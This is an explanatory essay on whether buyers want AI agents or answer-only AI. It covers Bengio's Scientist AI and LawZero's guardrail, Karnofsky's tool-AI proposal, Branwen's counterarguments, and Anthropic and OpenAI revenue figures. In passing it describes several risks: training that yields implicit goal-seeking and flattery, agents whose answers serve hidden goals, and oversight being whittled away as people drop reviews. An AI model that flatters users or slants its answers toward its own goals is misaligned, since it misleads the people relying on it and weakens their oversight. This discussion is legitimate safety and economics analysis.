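# Commercial demand for AI agents and for AI that only answers questions

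## What is the difference between AI that answers and AI that acts?

Companies sell general-purpose AI in two broad forms. One answers typed questions, and the other works on tasks the user describes, using other software along the way. Many products now offer both, so a sales figure for "AI" seldom shows which one customers wanted.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI and Google hope such systems will serve as virtual employees that can do practically any job a human can. An answer-only system, which researchers also call "non-agentic", returns explanations, predictions or probabilities and takes no action itself. If it outputs forecasts or probabilities, it is a predictor,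 which can be narrow, like a weather model, or general.

The distinction matters because of a safety proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make today's neural networks possible, wants developers to build very capable AI that understands the world but has no goals in it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such AI. The usual practical objection to his proposal is that customers want agents.

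### One late invoice, four systems

Suppose a customer is a month late paying a small company $4,000. A predictor trained on payment histories might give a 35% chance that the money arrives within two weeks if the company does nothing, and a 60% chance if somebody phones. Somebody at the company then decides whether the call is worth the trouble and, if so, makes it.

When the owner describes the situation to a chatbot, it explains the usual steps and writes a polite reminder. The owner still has to look up the amount, paste the text into an email and send it.

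A drafting assistant has access to the accounts and the mailbox. It finds the overdue invoice, fills in the amount and the date, attaches the original and leaves the email for the owner to approve. The owner still decides whether to send it, but this takes only a few seconds of reading and a click.

The owner needs to instruct the agent only once, for example to keep invoices from going unpaid for more than thirty days. The agent sends a reminder, checks the bank account three days later, finds no payment, sends a firmer reminder and records the outcome. The owner may not hear about this until the end of the month. If the customer had paid into a different account, the agent will have annoyed a good customer twice before the owner finds out.

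The predictor and the chatbot only give answers. The drafting assistant is a borderline case, because it reads private records and works through several steps but sends nothing without a person's consent. Anyone who adds up the sales of "agents" has to decide whether to include it, and that decision changes the total.

LawZero's overview of its research divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. The chatbot and the invoice agent may be equally intelligent, since both can use the same language model, but the agent also has a mailbox, a view of the bank account and a standing goal. LawZero plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence as much as possible.

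A scaffold connects the model to the mailbox. It is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions. For the invoice, the scaffold is a loop. It gives the model the ledger and the goal, gets back an instruction to send a second reminder, passes that to the mail program, waits, and then calls the model again with the new bank balance. Without the loop and the mail program, the system would be a chatbot. Customers can also turn an answer-only system into an agent by adding their own scaffold, which complicates any forecast of what such a system could earn.

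### Scientist AI

Bengio would not call a chatbot safe just because it has no tools and takes no actions. Today's models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for replies that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Flattery is a mild example. "Non-agentic" can therefore mean that a system lacks the means to act, which any buyer can see, or that it lacks goals, which depends on how its developer trained it and is hard for a buyer to check. Sales figures provide some evidence of demand for systems that cannot act, but very little evidence of demand for systems without goals.

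*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first described Bengio's Scientist AI as a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The late invoice shows how the parts fit together (the figures are invented). The owner asks whether the money will arrive within two weeks if the company sends the invoice again. The world model produces three explanations for the customer's silence: the invoice went astray (50% probability), the customer is short of cash (30%), or the customer disputes the bill (20%). The chance of payment within two weeks is 90% if the invoice went astray, 40% if cash is short and 10% if there is a dispute. The inference machine multiplies each chance by the probability of its explanation and adds the results: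 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59. The owner gets the answer, 59%, with the explanations behind it, and decides what to do.

The 2026 paper describes how such a system would work. The first stage, "contextualization", rewrites the training data so that claims look different from facts. If the customer emails that the payment went out yesterday, the system stores as fact only that the customer wrote this, and assigns a probability to whether the payment went out. In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate such probabilities. Its output Q(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x, approximates P₀(y | x, D), the probability a perfect reasoner would assign after updating the prior beliefs P₀ on the data D. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, like the three explanations above, and the Predictor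 averages over them. The developers never reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. The paper calls this "consequence invariance", and its safety argument depends heavily on it.

The third stage is a scaffold with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harm). If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system returns no prediction. A buyer would therefore get a product that sometimes gives no answer. The scaffold also includes search and tool use, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code handles them.

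The paper's main theorem caps the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The cap is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and the factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small but concedes that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent that somebody builds on top of the Predictor.

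All of this is still research. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and they leave empirical tests of its key assumptions to future work. No one yet knows whether the finished system would match the best commercial models at answering ordinary questions, and a buyer would care about that at least as much as about the proofs.

LawZero's funding has grown faster. It started with US$30 million, and The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* put the total at more than US$35 million when the Gates Foundation added a grant. The total was still about $35 million in April 2026, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio. LawZero then hoped to raise hundreds of millions with help from governments, and estimated that building a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost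 billions. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, which is in the range it hoped for but well short of the billions. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that C$150 million would come from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The chipmaker NVIDIA has also donated computing resources, as LawZero reported in July.

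LawZero also has no product yet. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) found a staff of roughly 40 and no settled view of what it would eventually sell. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, told him there were several possible routes, perhaps ending in an alternative to ChatGPT. The immediate aim is a guardrail for other companies' models. It would estimate the harm an agent's next action might do and block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio has since told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero has shifted its programme towards shorter-term goals because dangerous capabilities are arriving sooner than he expected. The guardrail is an answer-only product, but its customers are the people who run agents. Its sales would tend to rise and fall with its customers' sales, so even a very successful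 guardrail would not show that buyers will take answers in place of actions.

Nobody sells a general predictor of the kind Bengio describes, so demand for one has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as what people pay for chatbots, what narrow predictors have achieved, or how much good forecasts sell for. This evidence can overstate or understate demand. Some chatbot customers may be paying partly for flattery, which a Scientist AI would not supply. Others may be spending little because they cannot trust the answers, and they might pay more if they could.

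The AI companies' lack of interest is another hint, though a weak one. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the companies would be investing heavily in his design if it really were more capable, as Bengio believes it might be. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The first reason stopped applying when the theory paper came out in July, and the second is plausible but hard to test.

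### Revenue, run rate, realised value and consumer surplus

In arguments about what AI is worth, people conflate four quantities that can differ widely. Revenue is what customers have paid over a period. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so most of it has not been paid yet. Realised value is the gain a buyer can measure after using a system, such as profit, finished output or time saved. Consumer surplus is how much more users would have been willing to pay than they did.

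Suppose a firm starts selling an invoice agent in October for $100 a month. It has 10 customers in October, 20 in November and 40 in December, for a total of 70 monthly fees by the end of the year. Each customer would have paid up to $150 a month. The customers later find from their records that the agent saved them a total of $5,000 in staff time, before fees.

| Quantity | How it comes about | Amount |
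|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | 70 fees × $100 | $7,000 |
| Run rate in December | 40 customers × $100 × 12 months | $48,000 |
| Realised value | staff time saved | $5,000 |
| Consumer surplus | 70 fees × ($150 − $100) | $3,500 |

The run rate is almost seven times the revenue, and both figures are correct. The run rate describes a growing business better than the past year's revenue does, but it assumes that every month will bring in as much as December did. If half the customers cancel in January and nobody replaces them, the next twelve months will bring in $24,000.

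The last two rows seem to contradict each other. The customers spent $7,000 to save $5,000, yet they were willing to spend $10,500. They may expect the agent to improve, or they may be glad to avoid awkward phone calls, a benefit that financial records don't capture. They may also be wrong about what they are getting. Willingness to pay doesn't show which explanation is right, so a boom in sales is poor evidence that buyers are gaining anything.

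A system that only answers can benefit its users more than its revenue shows. Suppose an owner uses a free chatbot to word the reminder about the $4,000 payment, and would have paid $10 a month for the chatbot. This adds nothing to any company's revenue or run rate, but the owner still gets a surplus of $10 a month, plus a realised gain if the $4,000 comes in sooner. A very useful answer-only system could therefore earn its maker very little. The governments that fund LawZero might accept that, but a company that has to recover billions in training costs could not. The objection that customers want agents is mostly about the company's position.

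## Why might the benefits of AI need no autonomy, and why might buyers want it anyway?

The idea that AI could do most of its good without acting is older than LawZero. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps.

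Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Nearly all existing software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, so he expected that programmers could leave the execution out of a general AI too. He thought the result would be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent.

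Karnofsky wrote much more about why a tool would be safe than about why anyone would prefer one. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He did not deny this, but replied that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. His reply supports restraining developers but gives no reason to think customers would be content with tools.

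In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services". On this view, nobody needs a single autonomous system with broad goals, because the services together can do whatever such a system could do. But Drexler had described agents as useful products at the conference EA Global (2018), and one of the report's main examples is the self-driving car, which acts all the time. He argued against giving machines open-ended goals and strategic decisions, and many of the agents on sale today would be compatible with his view.

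In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues made the strongest claim for using a system that takes no actions at all in science. They describe research as a cycle in which scientists collect data, think of theories that would explain the data, design an experiment to help tell the theories apart, run it, and add the results to the data. A Scientist AI would supply the theories and propose the experiments, and people would run the experiments in a laboratory or a simulation.

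The system would favour experiments with a high "information gain", which measures how much the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories. As an invented example, suppose a drug works either by blocking a receptor or by slowing an enzyme, and both are equally likely. An experiment comes out positive 90% of the time if the drug blocks the receptor and 10% of the time if it slows the enzyme. Before the experiment, there is one bit of uncertainty about the result, the same as for a coin toss. Somebody who knew how the drug worked would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information gain. If the chances were 60% and 40% instead, the gain would be only 0.03 bits, and the system would be much less likely to propose the experiment. As the paper describes it, this calculation leaves out the months a laboratory might spend on the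 work.

### The case for answers alone

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of what people hope to get from advanced AI, such as new medicines and materials, is missing because nobody yet knows how to produce it.
2. A system can acquire the missing knowledge without pursuing goals in the world.
3. People, with the help of ordinary machines, can do whatever the knowledge calls for without losing most of the benefit.
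4. So AI without autonomy can deliver most of the benefit.

These arguments share the premise that knowledge is scarce and people can do the rest. Karnofsky and Bengio rely on it heavily. Drexler's argument requires only a weaker version, in which people choose the goals and machines may do much of the work.

Knowledge is scarcer in some tasks than in others. In drug research, a lack of knowledge is often the obstacle. The owner with the late invoice already knows that a reminder should go out, but lacks the time or inclination to send it. Much paid work is more like sending that reminder than finding a drug. Bengio and colleagues accept that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute", which is a large concession if the question is what companies will pay for. If buyers' measured gains came mainly from work that everybody already knew how to do, the argument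 would still apply to science but would cover only a small part of the market.

The claim that people can act on an AI's answers themselves is also empirical. If it were false, good answers would go unused. Laboratories would have long lists of promising compounds they had no staff to test, and managers would receive accurate forecasts and do nothing about them. Bengio and colleagues give protein structure prediction as the best-known case of progress without agentic AI. A predicted structure is immediately valuable to a researcher, but somebody still has to make a drug.

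Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about benefits, not sales. A patient gains just as much from a medicine whether people or machines ran the experiments. But a company selling AI that only answers questions has to persuade customers who could buy an agent instead.

Bengio and colleagues seem to expect the market to favour agents. They list profit among the forces driving developers towards agents and cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the future gains from human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion US dollars. They also argue that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems. They hope countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they had a safe way to obtain many of the benefits. They therefore use their claim about science more to argue for regulation than to forecast sales.

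### Why firms might remove the person

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who quotes Karnofsky at length and disagrees with him. The essay makes an economic argument and a technical one. People often conflate the two, but either could be right without the other.

The economic argument starts from the fact that the slowest step in a process limits the whole process. Branwen adds that as AI improves, the slowest or least reliable step is increasingly the person who checks its work or carries out its advice. A firm that removes this person becomes faster, cheaper or more accurate than its rivals, so they have to follow. He concludes that buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues more briefly that AI companies are building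 agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

The part about slow steps is arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours: nine for analysis and one for a person to approve the result and act on it. If AI does the analysis 90 times faster, in six minutes, the whole job takes an hour and six minutes. That is only about nine times faster, and the person now accounts for 91% of the time instead of 10%. Removing the person would make the job another eleven times faster, whereas without AI it would have saved only one hour in ten. So as AI gets better at answering, letting it act as well brings a larger proportional gain in speed.

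Whether the time matters depends on the business. Branwen's main example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to trade within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast, and its rivals will take the trades. Few businesses need such speed. Another hour makes no difference to an invoice that is already a month late. But the owner's labour is still a cost, so a person can be worth removing even when speed doesn't matter.

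Ignoring delay, it is worth having a person review an agent's action when the chance that the review catches a mistake, multiplied by the loss the mistake would cause, is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose a business owner's time is worth $60 an hour and she needs ten seconds to check a reminder before the agent sends it, which costs about 17 cents. If she catches a mistake in one reminder out of 200, and each mistake would cost $50 in goodwill, each review prevents an average loss of 25 cents, so she should keep checking. If the agent improves and she catches only one mistake in 400, the average falls to 12.5 cents and she should stop. For a $50,000 payment, she would want to keep checking until mistakes became extremely rare.

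So the economic argument is likely to succeed first where actions are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse. It also depends on how good people are at catching mistakes, and Branwen doubts that they stay good at it. People who mostly approve what a machine suggests lose the skill to judge it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation. If q falls because the overseer has stopped paying attention, the review is worth less even though the agent is no better. Removing the overseer may then be profitable, but that would not show that the agent is safe.

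His clearest case is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the computers were doing most of the playing, and people chose among suggested moves. Around 2007, according to Branwen, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now help mainly by preparing openings. This is good evidence that a person's contribution can go from large to negative in about ten years. But a chess program has complete information about the board, and an overseer who has information the machine lacks can remain useful even when the machine reasons better. For example, the owner may know about a payment that went into a different account, which the invoice agent has no access to.

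Branwen's aviation example is less convincing as evidence about buyers. He points out that human error causes the great majority of airline accidents, and he doubts that human pilots make flying safer overall. But airlines still put pilots in the cockpit because regulators and passengers expect them there. If he is right about safety, the example shows that rules and public trust can keep people in a process long after those people have stopped improving it.

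YouTube's recommendation system originally predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers replaced this with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for the results of its choices, so that it took account of what each recommendation led to later. In a 2019 talk that Branwen quotes, the lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The system now pursued an outcome, though it still only recommended videos and people were as involved as before. This suggests that goals themselves can be commercially valuable, even in a product that only makes recommendations. If so, Scientist AI may be at a commercial disadvantage, because its developers would never reward it for what its answers bring about.

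Google Maps may have the same problem. Karnofsky chose it because it had no single quantity to maximise. Branwen calls it a "secret agent", replying that Google is surely running experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and that drivers' responses feed back into the product. He is guessing about Google's internal practice, but it is reasonable to think that a company can steer an answer-only product towards a goal by keeping whichever version earns more. A seller of Scientist AI would have to give up at least some of this tuning, but its competitors would not.

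Branwen also makes the simpler claim in the essay that people want results and have never wanted advice for its own sake. In Branwen's example, nobody wants good directions; they want to be at their destination without having to drive. This is true of many journeys but less true of a diagnosis or a legal opinion, where customers may want to understand the answer and make the decision themselves. Comparing what the same customers pay for advice and for having the job done would show how widely the claim holds.

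Drexler partly answers the argument about cost. He accepts that supervising one independent agent might be an intolerable burden, but points out that agents can share what they learn. Suppose a thousand companies use the same invoice agent, and each eventually meets the same 500 unusual situations. If every owner has to advise her own agent, the owners answer 500,000 questions between them. If the agents pool the answers, they need only 500, or half a question per owner. Pooling makes it much less work to keep people involved, provided that the agents need advice about new situations and not approval for every action. But it does this by making supervised agents more affordable, so it helps Drexler's services more than a system that only answers.

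Branwen allows that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". This claim is hard to test, because any delay can count as a temporary obstacle. A fair test would need a market with no legal barrier, where agents already make no more mistakes than people and cost less to run. If most firms there still paid people to approve routine actions after several years, without losing business to firms that had stopped, the economic argument would be wrong for that market.

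### Why acting might make a system better at answering

Branwen considers his technical argument the more important one. If it is right, customers who want only answers should still buy them from an agent.

Its starting point is that some data are far more useful than others. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. A system that receives results for random doses will need on the order of a thousand results. A system that chooses the doses can test the middle of the range, discard half, test the middle of what is left, and finish after ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε can fall from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). This is a toy problem with noise-free results. Choosing the data also helps in real problems, but the savings are usually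 smaller.

Choosing data is an action, and Branwen counts much else that happens during learning as action too. A neural network can choose which part of an input to attend to or how long to work on a question. An algorithm can choose which examples the network trains on next, and can also design the network itself. Branwen cites many experiments at each of these levels, mostly from 2014 to 2022, in which adding such choices improved performance. He infers that the methods that make a system good at acting will also make it better at predicting, and that a pure tool will fall behind in both.

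His best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. Playing against itself then took it beyond any human player, because it could explore positions that never occur in human games. Programs that learn only from human games may also mishandle a strategy so bad that no human would try it, because they have never seen it. A predictor trained on records of what people have done could have similar blind spots.

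Branwen also offers what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also assumes that communication is harmless. An agent with goals may choose its answers to serve them, so even when it only communicates, it is not the same product for a buyer who wants an honest forecast. The proof also doesn't account for cost, and Branwen concedes that his more elaborate systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. For a given budget, the tool might therefore be better.

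A more important weakness is that most of the actions on his list take place inside a computer. AlphaGo played millions of games without affecting anything beyond its own machines. A developer could use self-play, let a model decide how long to think, and still sell a product that only answers questions. The technical argument therefore gives companies a reason to train systems by having them act, but much less reason to give the finished product access to email or a bank account.

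It does pose a problem for Scientist AI, whose safety depends on how it is trained. Bengio and colleagues want the system to learn from a fixed set of data, without feedback from the outside world. They would allow some of what Branwen recommends, since they accept that reinforcement learning could in principle tune the settings of the training process, as long as everything stays inside the computer. They also agree with him that well-chosen experiments are more useful than random data, which is why their system proposes experiments, but they disagree with him about who should carry them out.

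Waiting for human approval matters more when experiments are short. If a laboratory study lasts three months and a person needs a day to approve it, the approval adds about 1%. If a trial takes one second and approval takes a minute, the approval makes learning about sixty times slower. Branwen's example of a fast experiment is a robot arm learning to grip an object. Random movements almost never succeed, so a fixed record of them contains little to learn from. The arm has to try, adjust and try again thousands of times, and nobody could approve each attempt. His argument is strong for robots and for software that can test itself, but weak for clinical trials.

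When critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is an action, he replied that the tool could explain what data it needed and let people decide. People could then gradually let it skip some reviews, he added, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. That is sensible, but a tool could also turn into an agent this way, as people remove reviews one by one to save a little time.

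Large language models have complicated the technical argument since Branwen first made it. They acquired enormous general knowledge by predicting existing text that they had no role in choosing, which is more than his argument would lead one to expect from a passive learner. But early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 gave better answers by first working through a problem at length, which is close to what he predicted. Bengio and colleagues cite them approvingly for this. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. He takes this as a warning that a sufficiently good predictor may not remain just a tool.

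Researchers could test Branwen's technical argument directly by training two systems on the same budget, one on fixed data and the other free to choose its data and run experiments, and then comparing their answers to questions neither had seen. Branwen expects the second system's lead to grow as computers get faster and problems get harder. If the system with fixed data kept up as both became larger, his technical argument would fail, whether or not his economic argument held.

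### Bengio's concession about demand

By 2026 Bengio no longer disputed the claim about demand. In their interview that April, Wiblin asked him whether it was really central to Scientist AI that the system could not act. Bengio said he could have explained the idea better. He said he had put a lot of emphasis on predictors without goals, whereas the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals.

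He gave two answers to the problem this raises. The first was the guardrail, which needs only to predict harm. The second, which he thought might matter more, was to build an agent from an honest predictor, with similar safety guarantees. He described this as the next step in his research programme after the guardrail. He did not withdraw the claim that science can advance without autonomous AI, and nothing he said about demand contradicts it.

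Bengio's concession carries some weight because it went against the way he had been presenting his own proposal. But he is a computer scientist and was describing a general impression, not reporting sales. "Demanding and building" are also different things. Companies may build agents because customers are asking for them, because they expect customers to ask later, or because their competitors are building them. Only the first reason is evidence of demand, and measuring that demand requires looking at what customers have paid for.

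## How much AI revenue comes from answers and how much from actions?

Agents earned AI companies almost nothing in 2024. By September 2026 they brought in at least a fifth, and possibly as much as nine tenths, of the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest sellers of language models. The range is wide because the companies mostly report sales by how customers pay, which is weak evidence of whether those customers wanted an answer or a finished task.

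### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing in October 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. An amended version a week later added the summer months, bringing the total for January to September 2026 to $33.24 billion, of which $16.96 billion came in the last three months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The numbers could still change, since the information in the filing "is not complete and may be changed", according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

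Most of Anthropic's revenue is consumption-based, which means that customers pay for model use by the token (a word or part of a word). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports about $3.8 billion in consumption-based revenue for 2025 and $789 million from subscriptions. The consumption-based share was therefore 83%. For the first half of 2026, The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) also gives 83%, while Grandhi's *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (2026) gives 80%. Those shares amount to between $13.0 billion and $13.5 billion of the $16.3 billion total.

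Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, also breaks the revenue down by country, sales channel and size of customer. Customers in the United States account for 72% of first-half revenue, and customers who spend more than $100,000 a year account for 74%. These breakdowns don't separate agents from chatbots either.

Sales of Claude Code are more informative. It is an agent that programmers use from a command line or a code editor, and they can hand whole tasks over to it. Anthropic made it widely available in May 2025, and by July its run rate had passed $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). Later figures put it next to the company's total:

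- In August 2025 Claude Code had a run rate of over $500 million out of more than $5 billion, or about 10%, as Banker.bg's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025) reported from a company statement.
- In October it was nearly $1 billion out of almost $7 billion, or about 14%, according to Inc. Russia, which cites Reuters.
- By February 2026 it was $2.5 billion, according to InterCapital. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter as $4.7 billion, which makes $18.8 billion over a full year, so Claude Code's share was about 13%.

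The $2.5 billion figure soon went out of date. PitchBook (2026) still used it in June, noting that it was growing, although Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than doubled by then.

These shares are minimums for agents, because other companies also sell agents that run on Claude. Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, uses Anthropic's models, and its payments to Anthropic count as ordinary model use. The Decoder put Cursor's annualised revenue at $500 million in June 2025. Reuters reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If both were selling agents, counting their payments as agent revenue would have added 24 percentage points to the agents' share.

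Some AI revenue probably comes from customers who buy text to copy the model, rather than for ordinary answers or agent work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's replies. An honest predictor would presumably attract such laboratories too if it were good enough.

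According to the prospectus, employers on Claude's plan for large companies pay an average of under $75 a month for each office worker who doesn't program (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). This is not much more than the $60 a month that OpenAI charged for a business chatbot seat in late 2025. At $75 a month, or $900 a year, Anthropic would need about 75 million such users to match the $68 billion a year that it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. That number is conceivable, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, but most people use ChatGPT for free.

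Demand for agents also became less certain over the year. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to the Irish Times. Anthropic cites seasonal effects, while Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. Because so few customers have subscriptions, changes in usage affect revenue within weeks.

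### Why paying by the token is not the same as buying an agent

It's tempting to treat consumption-based revenue as money from agents and subscriptions as money from chat. But customers can buy answers or actions under either arrangement, as these invented cases show:

| | Wants answers | Wants actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pays by the token | An insurer has Claude summarise 10,000 claim letters | A software firm sells a coding agent that runs on Claude |
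| Pays by the month | A teacher asks the chatbot about the French Revolution | A programmer uses Claude Code on a monthly plan |

If the insurer's staff read the summaries and decide the claims, the AI has taken no action, however many tokens the insurer pays for. The programmer's monthly fee counts as subscription revenue even though an agent does the work. Large customers increasingly buy in several ways at once. Financial Express reports that by the third quarter of 2026, over half of Anthropic customers who spend at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

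Agents do bring in more revenue per task when customers pay by the token, though, because they use many more tokens. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. A customer sends a 2,000-token question, including an attached page, and gets a 500-token answer. Reading costs 1 cent and writing 1.25 cents, for a total of 2.25 cents.

Suppose an agent starts from the same 2,000 tokens and works in 30 steps. At each step it reads the whole record so far, writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results, such as the error messages from a test. In total it reads 30 × 2,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 712,500 tokens and writes 15,000. The bill is $3.94, or 175 times the price of the question. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the bill, because the record keeps growing. Sellers usually discount rereading, which reduces the gap but doesn't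 eliminate it.

At these prices, a company could receive 99 questions for every agent task and still earn 64% of its revenue from agents. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same effect at Anthropic, where revenue grows as customers deploy more agents and each task takes more tokens. Customers pay for the tokens a model uses whether or not it succeeds, so an agent that spends twenty steps making no progress earns its developer more than one that finishes the task in ten.

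### OpenAI's subscribers and the $20 billion correction

OpenAI depends much more on consumer subscriptions. In November 2025, Observer's *Sam Altman Projects OpenAI Revenue to Hit $20B* (2025) cited third-party estimates that consumer ChatGPT subscriptions brought in 55% to 60% of its revenue and business plans 25% to 30%. The remaining 15% to 20% came from the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, according to leaked accounts reported in *Выручка OpenAI оказалась на $20 млрд ниже прежних оценок* (2026). On that basis, consumers paid between $7.2 billion and $7.8 billion.

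Observer's breakdown has no separate line for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or for advertising. OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT plans, so part of what looks like chatbot revenue is agent revenue. Revenue from advertisements beside a chatbot's replies would count as answer revenue, even though the reader pays nothing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no advertising income and no plan to sell advertisements. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and doesn't expect to list before early 2027, so investors may have to wait some time for a better breakdown.

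Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion, while Observer puts it at $5.5 billion. Observer's figure is probably a run rate mistaken for revenue, because it is close to the $6 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) gives for that year.

A similar but much larger confusion arose in the autumn of 2026. In late September the press reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, but in October OpenAI told investors that it was almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher number came from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* relays a similar explanation, that the higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with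 other companies. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* instead attributes the error to investors, who applied 70% growth to an August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. It isn't clear who made the mistake, but none of these accounts describes a $20 billion fall in OpenAI's sales.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI leaves sales through such partners out of its figure. Reuters found that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through the two clouds, which kept about $351 million of it. Anthropic's revenue for the year was $4.59 billion by its own method, $4.24 billion after the clouds' fees, and $2.43 billion without any cloud sales. OpenAI has told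 investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions. Anthropic replies that normal accounting rules let it count the whole sale because it sets the prices and delivers the service.

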